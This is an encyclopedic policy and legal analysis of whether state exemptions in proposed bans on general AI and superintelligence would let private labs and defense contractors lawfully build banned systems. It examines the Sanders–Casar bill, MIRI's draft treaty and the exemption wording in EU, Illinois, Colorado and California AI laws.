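# Private AI labs and defense contractors building AI systems under government exemptions

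## Bans on general AI, exempt governments and the contractor question

General AI is an autonomous AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and members of the US Congress have proposed banning anyone from building it, or from building the still stronger systems called superintelligence. Under these proposals, companies could still make and sell tool AI, meaning systems limited in autonomy or scope, such as a program that reads X-rays or a chatbot that drafts letters while a person checks them.

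Governments often exempt themselves from the bans they draft. A state exemption is any rule, written or implied, that frees a government or its purposes from a restriction on AI. Under a ban with such an exemption, a defense ministry or an intelligence agency could lawfully pursue a system that nobody else may build. But these agencies mostly buy or commission large AI models from private companies instead of training their own. A company might therefore do work under government contract that the ban forbids it to do for itself, and it might finish the contract with something it could use for its own purposes. If that happened often enough, the ban would stop only the companies that had no government customer.

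### Three proposed bans

The shortest of the proposals is the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition of a few lines that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published in October 2025. Its signatories, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they define as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. They also welcome AI tools. The petition sets no threshold or penalty and doesn't list the parties it would bind, so it is unclear whether a government laboratory would have to stop as well. Senator Bernie Sanders cited it in an earlier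 bill, for a moratorium on new data centers, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to committee in March.

A much more detailed scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would regulate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would require approval and monitoring, and training below 10<sup>22</sup> would be unrestricted. The upper limit was low by industry standards even when the paper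 was written, which puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could continue to use existing models.

Compute is an attractive target for regulation because the chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and check what the chips are doing. Since better algorithms let developers build more capable systems with the same compute, the proposal would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone has a human-level system that can automate AI research, so their ban would cover work well short of superintelligence.

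The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of the three to have reached a legislature. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 in a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that the full text was not yet out. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September and published its text, which Stan (2026) described two days later in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

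The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers building or deploying superintelligence, which Stan reports the text defines as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he praised medical uses. He also said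 it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, who worked from the section-by-section summary, describes the last of these as a warning sign to watch for, which is much weaker than a ban.

The compute limits in the two detailed proposals differ by a factor of ten. A company that trained another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would break MIRI's agreement but would not trigger the Sanders–Casar pause. The definitions of the forbidden system also differ, and the bill's sponsors have described theirs in two slightly different ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to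 do so. Their press release on the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, and Stan's account of the bill text agrees with the press release.

The difference in verbs matters because general AI includes a system that merely matches people. The summary's wording plainly forbids such a system, while under the press release's wording it might escape the permanent ban and be subject only to the pause, the charter and the rules on precursors. Such a system may not be hypothetical. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's Astra model could qualify as artificial general intelligence. Brockman is an interested party, but his claim gives some idea of how hard companies and regulators would fight over the definition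 once money and prison terms depended on it.

None of these bans is in force. The Statement is not binding, and MIRI's agreement has no signatories; its drafters write that the political will for it does not yet exist. The bill had no number on the day it was introduced. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill is unlikely to pass, given a Republican-controlled Congress and a president who resists sweeping federal oversight. So any claim about what contractors would do under a ban depends on a ban passing and exempting the state.

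### Why a state would exempt itself

The second condition needs some defense, because the people behind these proposals have not asked for an exemption. The Statement contains no exemption. Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, and neither their one-page summary nor their press release mentions a carve-out for defense or intelligence agencies. Whether a federal agency counts as an "entity" under this wording is a difficult question of statutory interpretation. Scher and colleagues design their verification so that the United States and China can each be sure the other has no secret project.

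MIRI leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want treaties that would bar governments too, according to a footnote in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the companion site for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the danger lies in the system, it makes little difference whether a company or a government has it. They aren't trying to move the technology from corporations to states.

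But drafters don't have the final say over a law or a treaty, and states openly give reasons for wanting an exemption.

American officials most often cite rivals as their reason. Speaking at the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States meant to stay ahead of China. An official who believes this will not give up the technology because of a foreign promise. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. MIRI's own estimate gives that objection some support. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. The estimate is rough, since it dates from 2025 and rests on the gap between published models, but it will not reassure anyone who worries about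 China. But China can make the same argument. If the United States exempts its military in case China cheats, China has the same reason to exempt its own, and each exempt program then confirms the fear that led to the other.

A treaty that solved the problem of rivals would worsen a separate concern, secrecy. To show that it is complying, a defense agency would have to let outsiders learn where its chips are and what it runs on them. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information through verification as a drawback of their plan, but they think it is acceptable. A general who uses the same data center for targeting software may well disagree, and the simplest way to keep inspectors out is to exempt military computing from the agreement.

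Another idea is sovereignty over defense, which holds that a state answers to no outside body for how it arms itself. Trump told the same UN assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A milder version of the idea appears in a 2026 US bill on military AI, which defines a frontier model as one that the defense secretary designates as having significant national security relevance because of its scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). The secretary would consult others, including the Secretary of Commerce, but the defense department would make the designation. The bill exempts nobody from a ban, but it suggests that lawmakers who want rules for military AI tend to let the department decide what those rules cover.

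Other sources support expecting an exemption, or at least something short of a universal halt. Katalina's *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) argues that states are unlikely to agree to stop all frontier development, and cites America's pro-growth AI policy and Europe's turn toward "innovation". The European Union's AI Act, the broadest existing AI statute, already excludes systems for military, defense and national security purposes. This evidence doesn't prove that a future ban would contain an exemption, but it suggests that a ban with one is more likely than a ban without one.

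Closing every loophole for companies would not remove the danger MIRI describes, since an exempt state could cause the catastrophe with no company involved. The contractor question matters most to people who can accept a state holding general AI but not a private company. Sanders sometimes argues this way when he objects to a handful of technology executives writing their own rules. The question also matters to MIRI's side because every company that learns to build a banned system is one more place from which the knowledge can spread.

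### What frontier labs and integrators do

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. It runs enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialized chips, which adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so the labs guard their best weights closely and mostly sell access over a network. An integrator, such as Palantir, builds other firms' models into government software. It connects a model to an agency's databases, controls which officials may see which records, obtains the security approvals for a secret network and designs the screens that analysts use. An agency that wants a working system usually needs both kinds of work, and it may not deal directly with the lab whose model it uses.

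Disputes over what a contractor takes away repeatedly involve two techniques for reusing a finished model. Fine-tuning is training the model further for a particular use, and it costs far less than the original training. Distillation is training another model on the finished model's outputs so that it gains some of the same ability. A company needs a large number of a model's answers to distill it, but does not need the weights, so locking the weights in a government vault does not by itself prevent the company from copying the model's ability.

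The contractor channel consists of the agreements under which a private company builds, adapts or runs AI for an exempt government. Some are ordinary purchases. In the United States, many are other transaction agreements, which are defense agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules, often for prototypes. Their terms are negotiable, including who owns the results, and a lab with a product the military badly wants is in a strong position to bargain over them.

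### What counts as a loophole

In this section, a loophole is a result in which a private company lawfully gains, for its own ends, what the ban's drafters meant to deny it. This meaning is narrower and more useful here than the common one, which covers almost any rule people dislike.

If a company trains a banned model for the military, hands it over and keeps nothing but its fee, it has profited without gaining general AI, just as a shipyard doesn't gain a navy by building a destroyer. This is how the exemption is meant to be used. People can object to it on other grounds, including MIRI's, but they are then objecting to the exemption itself.

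Now suppose the contract requires the company to leave the weights in a government facility, and an engineer copies them out. The company has gained exactly what the ban denies it, but this is a breach, because it has broken the contract and probably several criminal statutes. Katalina's essay aptly compares breaches and loopholes to tax evasion and tax avoidance. Evasion is a crime, while avoidance, which multinationals practice right up to the legal line, produces much of the same result with audited books to prove that it is legal. She guesses that such companies get away with perhaps 80 percent of what the law was supposed to prevent, though the number is an illustration and she offers no measurement behind it. More inspectors and stiffer penalties can reduce breaches, but only a change in the wording can close a loophole, because a company using one is obeying the law.

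The line between a loophole and a breach can depend on how a court reads the ban. Sanders and Casar would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" it, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the corporate death penalty for companies. A court that read "circumvent" broadly might treat some contracts designed to avoid the ban as violations, while a narrow reading would allow them. Lawyers have long argued over similar clauses in tax law, and AI companies would probably hire equally capable lawyers to contest this one.

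A company that lobbies Congress to widen an exemption is trying to change what the ban prohibits, openly and usually within its rights. It gains nothing until Congress agrees. If Congress knowingly allows the company to build general AI for sale, that is a political decision to weaken the ban rather than a loophole. The case is harder when the company's lobbyists propose a vague phrase and legislators accept it without seeing what it permits. The result can then be a loophole, because the legislators still meant to deny the company what it obtains.

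The remaining difficulty is deciding what the ban is meant to deny contractors. The weights of a banned model surely count, and so does a second model distilled from it. Know-how is less clear. A team that has trained general AI has learned which data mattered, which methods failed and how to keep the run stable, and it keeps that knowledge when the contract ends. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research toward superintelligence as well as large training runs, so know-how fairly clearly counts under MIRI's agreement. Sanders and Casar frame theirs as a ban on developing and deploying certain systems, which leaves more room for argument. The sensible reading is that know-how counts when it brings a company closer to building its own general AI than the ban would otherwise have allowed. General experience of working with soldiers or running a data center does not meet that test.

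### The argument in four premises

The claim that a state exemption would become a loophole for private companies rests on four premises:

1. The exemption reaches private companies that work for the state.
2. The state relies on those companies to build general AI.
3. What the companies build or learn stays useful to them outside the contract.
4. State supervision does not prevent them from using it there.

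If all four premises hold, the company gains privately what the ban forbids. The argument fails if any one of them is false, though it may fail for one country or type of contract and hold for another.

Whether a government exemption covers private companies depends on how the law is worded. An exemption for "the armed forces" may or may not protect a company they hire, while an exemption for "national security purposes" may protect even a company that has no government contract. A contractor who isn't covered commits an offense by training a banned model, even if a government agency asked for it.

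Defense agencies rely on frontier labs today, but they mostly buy versions of products the labs already sell to everyone. A ban would end that arrangement for general AI. With no lawful commercial product to adapt and no commercial revenue to pay for training, the state would have to commission and fund the whole system. It might still turn to the labs, because they have the people and the experience, or it might hire those people and do the work in a national laboratory, as some proposals for state or multinational projects suggest. Current contracts are evidence of where the skills are, but they can't settle what a government would do once it was the only permitted customer.

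The premise about usefulness depends on whether the company keeps the weights, the outputs, the training methods, or only the staff after the contract ends. It could be false if the military's system were so specialized that nothing in it helped with anything else. That seems unlikely for general AI, which is meant to do most things, but more plausible for software that an integrator writes to fit a single agency's databases.

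The premise about supervision is ambiguous. A state might fail to prevent a private use because it never forbade it, or because it forbade the use but didn't notice when it happened. The company benefits either way, but lawfully only in the first case. The four premises therefore lead to a loophole only if the contract, the license and the general law leave the company free to act. Otherwise, they lead to an undetected breach. People who make the argument tend to treat the two as the same, understandably, since the danger is similar, but they require different remedies and different evidence. A loophole should be visible in the terms of the agreement, whereas an undetected breach leaves very little written evidence.

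### Five test cases

Arguments about "government AI contracts" easily go wrong because the phrase can refer to work on anything from a search tool on a secure laptop to a superintelligence program. Five cases cover most of this range.

| Case | What the company does | Who keeps the weights | Loophole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed tool | Puts a permitted tool on a secret network | Either party | No |
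| Adapted model | Fine-tunes a lawful commercial model for the military | Usually the company, sometimes with a copy for the state | No |
| Government-held model | Trains a banned model in a state facility | The state | Only if know-how or outputs lawfully leave for private use |
| Company-held model | Trains the same model in its own data center | The company | Yes, unless binding terms rule out every private use |
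| Speculative model | Trains a banned model without a contract, hoping to sell it to the state | The company | Yes if the exemption covers purposes; otherwise a breach |

The installed tool is the simplest case. A company takes software that it may lawfully sell to a bank or a hospital and installs it on a classified network. The ban does not cover that software, so the company needs no exemption to supply it, and working on a classified network does not let the company do anything more elsewhere. Such software can help choose missile targets, and there may be good reasons to outlaw that use, but a ban on general AI does not do so.

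An adapted model starts as a lawful commercial model, which the company then trains further on military manuals or intelligence reports, or changes so that it no longer refuses questions about weapons. The company earns money and keeps its own weights, but if the model was legal before and stays below the line afterwards, the company gains nothing that the ban denies it. However, fine-tuning can make a model more capable as well as more specialized. The definition in the sponsors' one-page summary of the Sanders–Casar bill covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level. On that wording, a commercial model that modest military fine-tuning would push over the line was already unlawful before any military work began. Under a definition based only on a model's current abilities, the legal problem would begin with the fine-tuning. Under either definition, the case would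 then involve a banned system and no longer count as an adapted model.

When the government keeps the model, the company still builds general AI, but its engineers train it in a state facility on the state's chips and leave the weights there. For the system itself, this is the intended use of the exemption. The company keeps what its engineers learned, along with any outputs or research results the contract allows. If it may use the new training methods in its next commercial model, and they bring that model closer to general AI than the ban would otherwise have allowed, the company has a loophole, though a smaller one than a copy of the weights would give it. There is no loophole if the state forbids such use and enforces the rule.

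The company-held model differs from the government-held one only in its location. The company trains the same banned system in its own data center and keeps the weights there, while the agency gets access over a secure connection, much as commercial customers do now. Unless the agreement says otherwise, the company can study the system, distill it, use it to write code for its other products, and have it help design a successor, although its competitors would go to prison for building the same system. This is the clearest loophole of the five. A strict contract could forbid all these uses, and the company's legal position would then resemble that of a warehouse storing someone else's explosives. But the state would be relying entirely on the company to obey the contract, with the system on the company's premises and run by its staff.

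A company might train a banned system speculatively, without a contract, expecting that some ministry will want it once it exists. Defense suppliers sometimes develop products this way, at their own expense and in the hope of a sale. If the exemption covers only the state and those it has hired, the company has clearly broken the ban, and a later sale would not change that unless the law let the state forgive the offense retroactively. If the exemption instead covers any development "for national security purposes", the company can claim that purpose from the first day, with no agency to set terms or check whether the claim is true. It would then have the weights, the know-how and a lawful excuse for both without a government contract.

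## How exemptions are worded and which wordings reach a company

A company that builds general AI for a government can rely on the government's exemption only if the wording covers companies. No ban is in force yet, so that wording doesn't exist. But lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have exempted governments from milder AI laws, and whoever drafts a ban will probably borrow from those texts. Some of these exemptions depend on who does the work, and others on its purpose or on whether a federal agency has a contract for it. A few states exclude certain government activity from their definition of harm. Depending on which wording a ban uses, a company that trains a model for an army could be exempt or guilty of a crime.

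### Exemptions for the state alone

The narrowest wording is in a 2026 Illinois law that puts safety and disclosure duties on frontier developers, defined as any "person" who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists individuals, companies and associations as persons, along with "any other nongovernmental organization". An army laboratory that trained such a model with its own staff would not be a person, so it would have no duties under the act. A company that the army hired to train the model would still have its usual duties, because it remains nongovernmental even when the government pays it.

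American courts often presume the same limit when a statute leaves "person" undefined. That presumption could decide what the Sanders–Casar bill means, since the bill, according to its sponsors' summary, forbids any "person or entity" to build superintelligence, and the summary names no exemption. The leading recent case is *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). Return Mail, a company with a patent on a way of processing undeliverable letters, accused the Postal Service of infringing it. Under a 2011 statute, "a person" who did not own a patent could ask the Patent Office to review it. The Postal Service requested a review, and the Patent Office's appeal board ruled against the patent.

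The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Postal Service had no right to ask, because a federal agency was not a "person" under the statute. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion started from the long-standing presumption that "person" does not include the government. Congress can override that presumption, but a court needs some positive sign in the text or context that it meant to. The opinion also relied on the Dictionary Act, which supplies default definitions for federal statutes. Its definition of "person" includes individuals, corporations and partnerships but doesn't mention governments.

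Applied to a ban on general AI, the presumption would help agencies but not their suppliers. The Defense Department could argue that the ban does not apply to it because it is not a "person." A lab working for the department could not make that argument, because the Dictionary Act's definition of "person" explicitly includes corporations. A ban that does not mention the government could therefore exempt agencies without any legislator having voted for the exemption, while still covering every private company.

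Agencies would probably lose that argument. The sponsors' summary adds "or entity", and lawmakers often use that word for public bodies. California's frontier AI law mentions a "federal government entity", and the EU's AI Act refers to entities that may be public or private. Neither text controls the meaning of an act of Congress, but both show that the word can readily cover public bodies. The Supreme Court has also applied "no person" on its own to the government. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), it held that a federal ban on intercepting telephone calls covered federal agents who had tapped smugglers' lines, partly because general words in a statute meant to prevent wrongs can bind the government too. A ban meant to prevent human extinction looks more like the wiretapping law than the patent statute. In the agencies' favor, the bill's "corporate death penalty" makes sense only for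 companies, and a court might infer that Congress had companies in mind.

If the exemption covers only the state, the company remains under the ban, unless a court extends the agency's protection to it or prosecutors decline to charge it for doing what the Pentagon asked. The first premise of the loophole argument then fails. But such a narrow exemption would also create a problem for the state. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear warheads, so an exemption limited to government employees would exclude much of the workforce that the government would want for an AI project. Agencies would press for a wider exemption, such as the one the European Union has already written.

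### Exemptions for a purpose

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases its military exemption on what people do with an AI system and why. Article 2(3) excludes a system "where and in so far" as someone places it on the market, puts it into service or uses it "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A company's position depends on all three of the quoted phrases.

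The phrase about entities extends the exemption to companies. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the articles without overriding them, states that the entity may be public or private. A defense contractor therefore needs no special permission to benefit. It also doesn't need a contract, since neither the article nor the recital mentions one.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a company sells one system both to an army and to hospitals, the company has to comply with the act, because the system is no longer only for military use. The words "in so far" apply the exemption to each activity separately, so the army may still use that system for its own purposes outside the act, even though the company must make the product compliant. The words "with or without modification" exempt an army's military use of a civilian product whether or not the army changes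 it, for example by retraining it to pick targets.

A drafter could easily miss that the exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not developing it. Earlier drafts did cover development. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that several other civil-society groups endorsed, reproduces the European Commission's original proposal, which excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The omission makes little difference to developers under the AI Act, which mostly doesn't regulate research until a product reaches the market. But a ban on building general AI would make development itself the offense. If a legislature copied Article 2(3) unchanged into such a ban, armies could buy and run a model that nobody could lawfully train. To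 fix this, the legislature would have to restore "developed", which would let a company claim the exemption from the first day of training.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law raised this difficulty while the act was still in draft, asking whether it would cover a system that a company built on its own initiative, without public procurement, to sell to governments for military purposes only. The final wording favors the company. A firm that builds a targeting system on speculation and offers it only to defense ministries appears to meet every condition in Article 2(3), even if no ministry wanted it.

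General AI would make such a claim harder to check. An inspector can often tell missile guidance software from a program that schedules hospital beds, but a system that does most intellectual work has no technical feature that makes it military. The only evidence of its purpose would be the company's own documents and customer list, and the list would be empty before the first sale. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law considered it practically and legally impossible to decide in advance that any technology was exclusively for national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold nominally for national security. Governments allegedly also used it for ordinary law enforcement, and human rights violations followed in many countries.

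The same paper warned that a national security exemption could bring back systems that the act prohibits. The act forbids some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of live facial recognition in public places, and its military exclusion lifts those prohibitions as well as the paperwork requirements. This makes the AI Act a closer model for a ban than the American state laws, which mostly require companies to disclose information.

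#### Models and systems

The AI Act's exclusion may not cover the models that frontier labs train. Article 2(3) and Recital 24 mention only AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from general-purpose AI models. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many products. The Act treats a model as a component and gives its supplier separate duties. Read literally, the Act would require a company that placed a general-purpose model on the European market to meet those duties even if its only customers were armies.

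The history of the exclusion for scientific research supports the literal reading. The draft that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law quotes excluded "AI systems", and the final version excludes "AI systems or AI models". Legislators could have made the same addition to the military exclusion but didn't. The opposing argument is that Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' powers over national security, which a government could invoke for a model as easily as for a system. It would also be odd to exempt a targeting system while regulating the model inside it.

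The literal reading seems stronger for a lab that sells the model as a separate product. The choice of reading matters little today, because the frontier labs sell largely the same models to civilians and have to comply anyway. It would matter a great deal under a ban. The MIRI agreement and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill both apply based on the amount of computation in a training run, so they cover a model before anyone has built a system around it. An exemption for "systems" might therefore not protect the company that trained the model.

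#### When a military system moves to civilian use

Under the recital, the act applies to a military system if someone uses it "temporarily or permanently for other purposes", such as humanitarian work or policing. That user should then make sure the system complies, unless it already does. So if an army lends its surveillance software to a police force, the recital places the duty on the police force rather than on the company that built the software.

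If a ban adopted this rule, it would be stricter than proponents of the loophole argument assume. Suppose a lab lawfully trained general AI for a defense ministry, kept the weights in its own data center and then had the model write code for its commercial products. That use is not military, so the exclusion would no longer cover it and the lab would be in breach of the ban. Distilling the model into a commercial one would also be a breach, for the same reason. But the rule applies to the system and not to methods or staff, so the lab could still start another project using everything its engineers had learned from the military work.

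Critics of the AI Act think the rule comes too late even for the system itself. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) interviews several of them. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that by the time a military system reaches a civilian market, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify countered that military AI is already governed, since defense systems must meet procurement, certification and operational standards. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX doubted that these standards were enough for systems that keep changing after delivery.

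Gambula's point is fair but limited, because procurement standards test whether a weapon works and is safe for its users, not whether its maker can put the same technology to civilian use. Besliu found that two companies in EU-funded military AI projects, Germany's Hensoldt and Spain's Indra, also develop technology with civilian uses. Neither had explained what internal controls keep knowledge, data and tools from passing between the two sides. This shows that, under a purpose exemption, one company can do both kinds of work and be relied on to keep them apart. It isn't evidence that anything has passed between them.

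#### Whether European courts would accept it

The AI Act's exclusion for private companies may be open to legal challenge. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that it departs from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned telecom and internet companies that governments had ordered to retain their customers' data. The court held that the national security exception covers only what a state does by itself, and that EU law applies to duties a government imposes on private companies in a field that EU law regulates. The AI Act makes no such distinction and excludes public and private entities alike. The court was interpreting the EU's founding treaties, which rank above ordinary legislation, so it could in principle hold that the act's exclusion goes too far.

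Vogiatzoglou says only that the exclusion "arguably" conflicts with the case law, and the caution is justified. In *La Quadrature du Net*, governments were trying to escape rules that the EU had already made for private companies, whereas in the AI Act, EU legislators were deciding the scope of new rules. The treaties limit what a member state can withhold from EU law, but it is much less clear that they oblige the EU to regulate everything it could. A court that accepted this argument would leave the exclusion in place, but a company whose military system used personal data from private sources would still have to obey data protection law.

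According to Verfassungsblog, member states first sought an exception for both public and private actors in 2021, in response to the court's ruling, while negotiating a separate law on electronic privacy. The text in the AI Act is nearly the same, so European governments knew that "regardless of the type of entity" would cover their contractors, and they wanted it to. Future drafters of a ban may also want its exemption to cover contractors.

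Vogiatzoglou doubts that companies will exploit the exclusion much. A company that wanted to sell to both armies and civilians would need two versions of its system, one of which complied with the act. The act's requirements are fairly basic, so building a purely military version just to avoid them might not be worthwhile. This reasoning is sensible for the AI Act, but a ban would encourage companies to use the exemption. They would have no lawful civilian version to sell, and the exempt version would be the only general AI they could lawfully build.

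The exemption's reach would then depend on who decided what counts as national security. The Court of Justice reserves the term for grave threats to the basic structures of the state, such as terrorism, and treats lesser or more general threats as matters of public security, where EU law applies. As Verfassungsblog points out, agencies cannot easily draw this line in advance, and the Commission and national authorities have to enforce it until a case reaches the court. A company that claimed a national security purpose for its training run would often be seeking approval from a government that hoped to buy the resulting model.

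### Exemptions for a contract

An exemption can avoid arguments about purpose by depending on whether a contract exists. Colorado took this approach in its 2024 AI act, a law against discrimination by "high-risk" systems that help decide things like loans, jobs and school places. According to the text reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, the act did not apply to a developer, deployer or other person "performing work under, or in connection with, a contract with" the US Department of Commerce, the Department of Defense or NASA. The exemption did not cover work on a high-risk system that "is used to make, or is a substantial factor in making, a decision" about employment or housing.

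An exemption for work "under" a contract covers the company that signed it, while one for work "in connection with" a contract reaches much further. If Palantir held a Pentagon contract and bought access to a frontier lab's model, the lab's work would plainly be connected with that contract, even though the lab had no contract with the Pentagon. The same might be true of the company that rented out the data center. The list of departments covered work for the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, but not work for the CIA.

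The clause also had a drafting fault that would be serious in a ban. Another exemption in the same subsection began with "insofar as", which limited it to the system that a federal agency had approved, but the contract clause had no such limit. Read literally, it exempted a company doing any work connected with a Pentagon contract from the whole act, even for products it sold to Colorado banks. A judge would probably reject this reading, because the act required the company to show that its "action" qualified for the exemption, and that word suggests that each activity has to qualify separately. But a company with a lot at stake would still argue for the literal reading.

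A further subsection exempted any AI system "acquired by or for" the federal government, again except for employment and housing decisions. It covered every federal agency, including the CIA, and applied to the product rather than the company. If the Army buys a license for a commercial model, it is unclear whether the exemption covers only the Army's copy or the model in general, including the version everyone else uses. The distinction matters little for an ordinary product, but when general AI runs in a company's own data center, the Army may have no separate copy and instead use the company's single set of weights over a network.

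Courts have had little chance to settle any of this. The frontier lab xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a law to repeal and replace the act on 14 May 2026, before its postponed start date of 30 June. The replacement takes effect in January 2027. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the original act over the summer.

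The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops both clauses. It keeps special rules for insurers, health providers and some creditors, but has no exemption for federal contractors or for systems that the federal government buys. It may not need one, because it covers only technology that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as housing, education and credit, which excludes most military software. A contractor whose software did influence such decisions would now have the same duties as any other company. Colorado's change shows that an American AI law can omit a contract exemption, although a legislature regulating credit decisions has much less reason to worry about the Pentagon than one banning general AI.

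California has a more careful contract clause in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. A provision near the end of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) suspends the act "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. "To the extent" means that only the conflicting duty is suspended. If a Pentagon contract forbade a lab to reveal a model's existence, the lab could leave out the public report on that model but would still have to obey the rest of the law.

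The clause is also narrower than Colorado's because it requires the developer itself to have the contract. At least on its face, it would not cover a lab that supplied the Pentagon through Palantir.

This clause is harmless in a disclosure law, but it could make a ban ineffective. If a contract required a company to train general AI, it would strictly conflict with a law that forbade the training, and the law would not apply. Any federal agency could then exempt a company by writing the forbidden work into a contract, and the two would decide the scope of the exemption without a vote in Congress or a license from a regulator.

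The California wording could let a company build general AI for the state while still banning the company from using it privately. A contract term that merely allowed private use would not strictly conflict with the ban, because the company could obey both by not using the model privately. To create a conflict, the term would have to require private use, and an agency would have trouble explaining why it needed that. Colorado's wording is looser, since a company could argue that some private uses were "in connection with" the contract, such as testing the military model on commercial work.

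### Exemptions in the definition of harm

SB 53's second clause for the federal government works differently from the first, by narrowing a definition. Many of the law's duties concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, and escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from several sources, including "lawful activity of the federal government".

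Under this clause, a lab doesn't have to plan for damage caused by lawful federal activity, but no lab is exempt from the law itself. One that sells to the Pentagon must still publish its framework and reports. If a federal agency lawfully used the lab's model for an unsupervised cyberattack that destroyed two billion dollars' worth of equipment, the size and type of the damage would meet the definition, but the lab would not have had to assess or reduce that risk. If the lab lost control of the model and people died, it would still have to report the incident, because the law lists loss of control separately.

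SB 53's definition of the risk is better read as exempting what an agency does with a finished model, while leaving the company responsible for making it. A contractor might plausibly argue that training a model for an agency is itself an activity of the federal government, since governments act through contractors all the time. But the definition refers to "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which treats development as something the company does. And when California's legislators wanted to protect a company's federal contracts, they wrote a separate clause that mentioned contracts.

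The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the exclusion for federal activity among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A harm definition is a convenient place for such a concession because it looks technical and draws less attention than a section headed "Exemptions".

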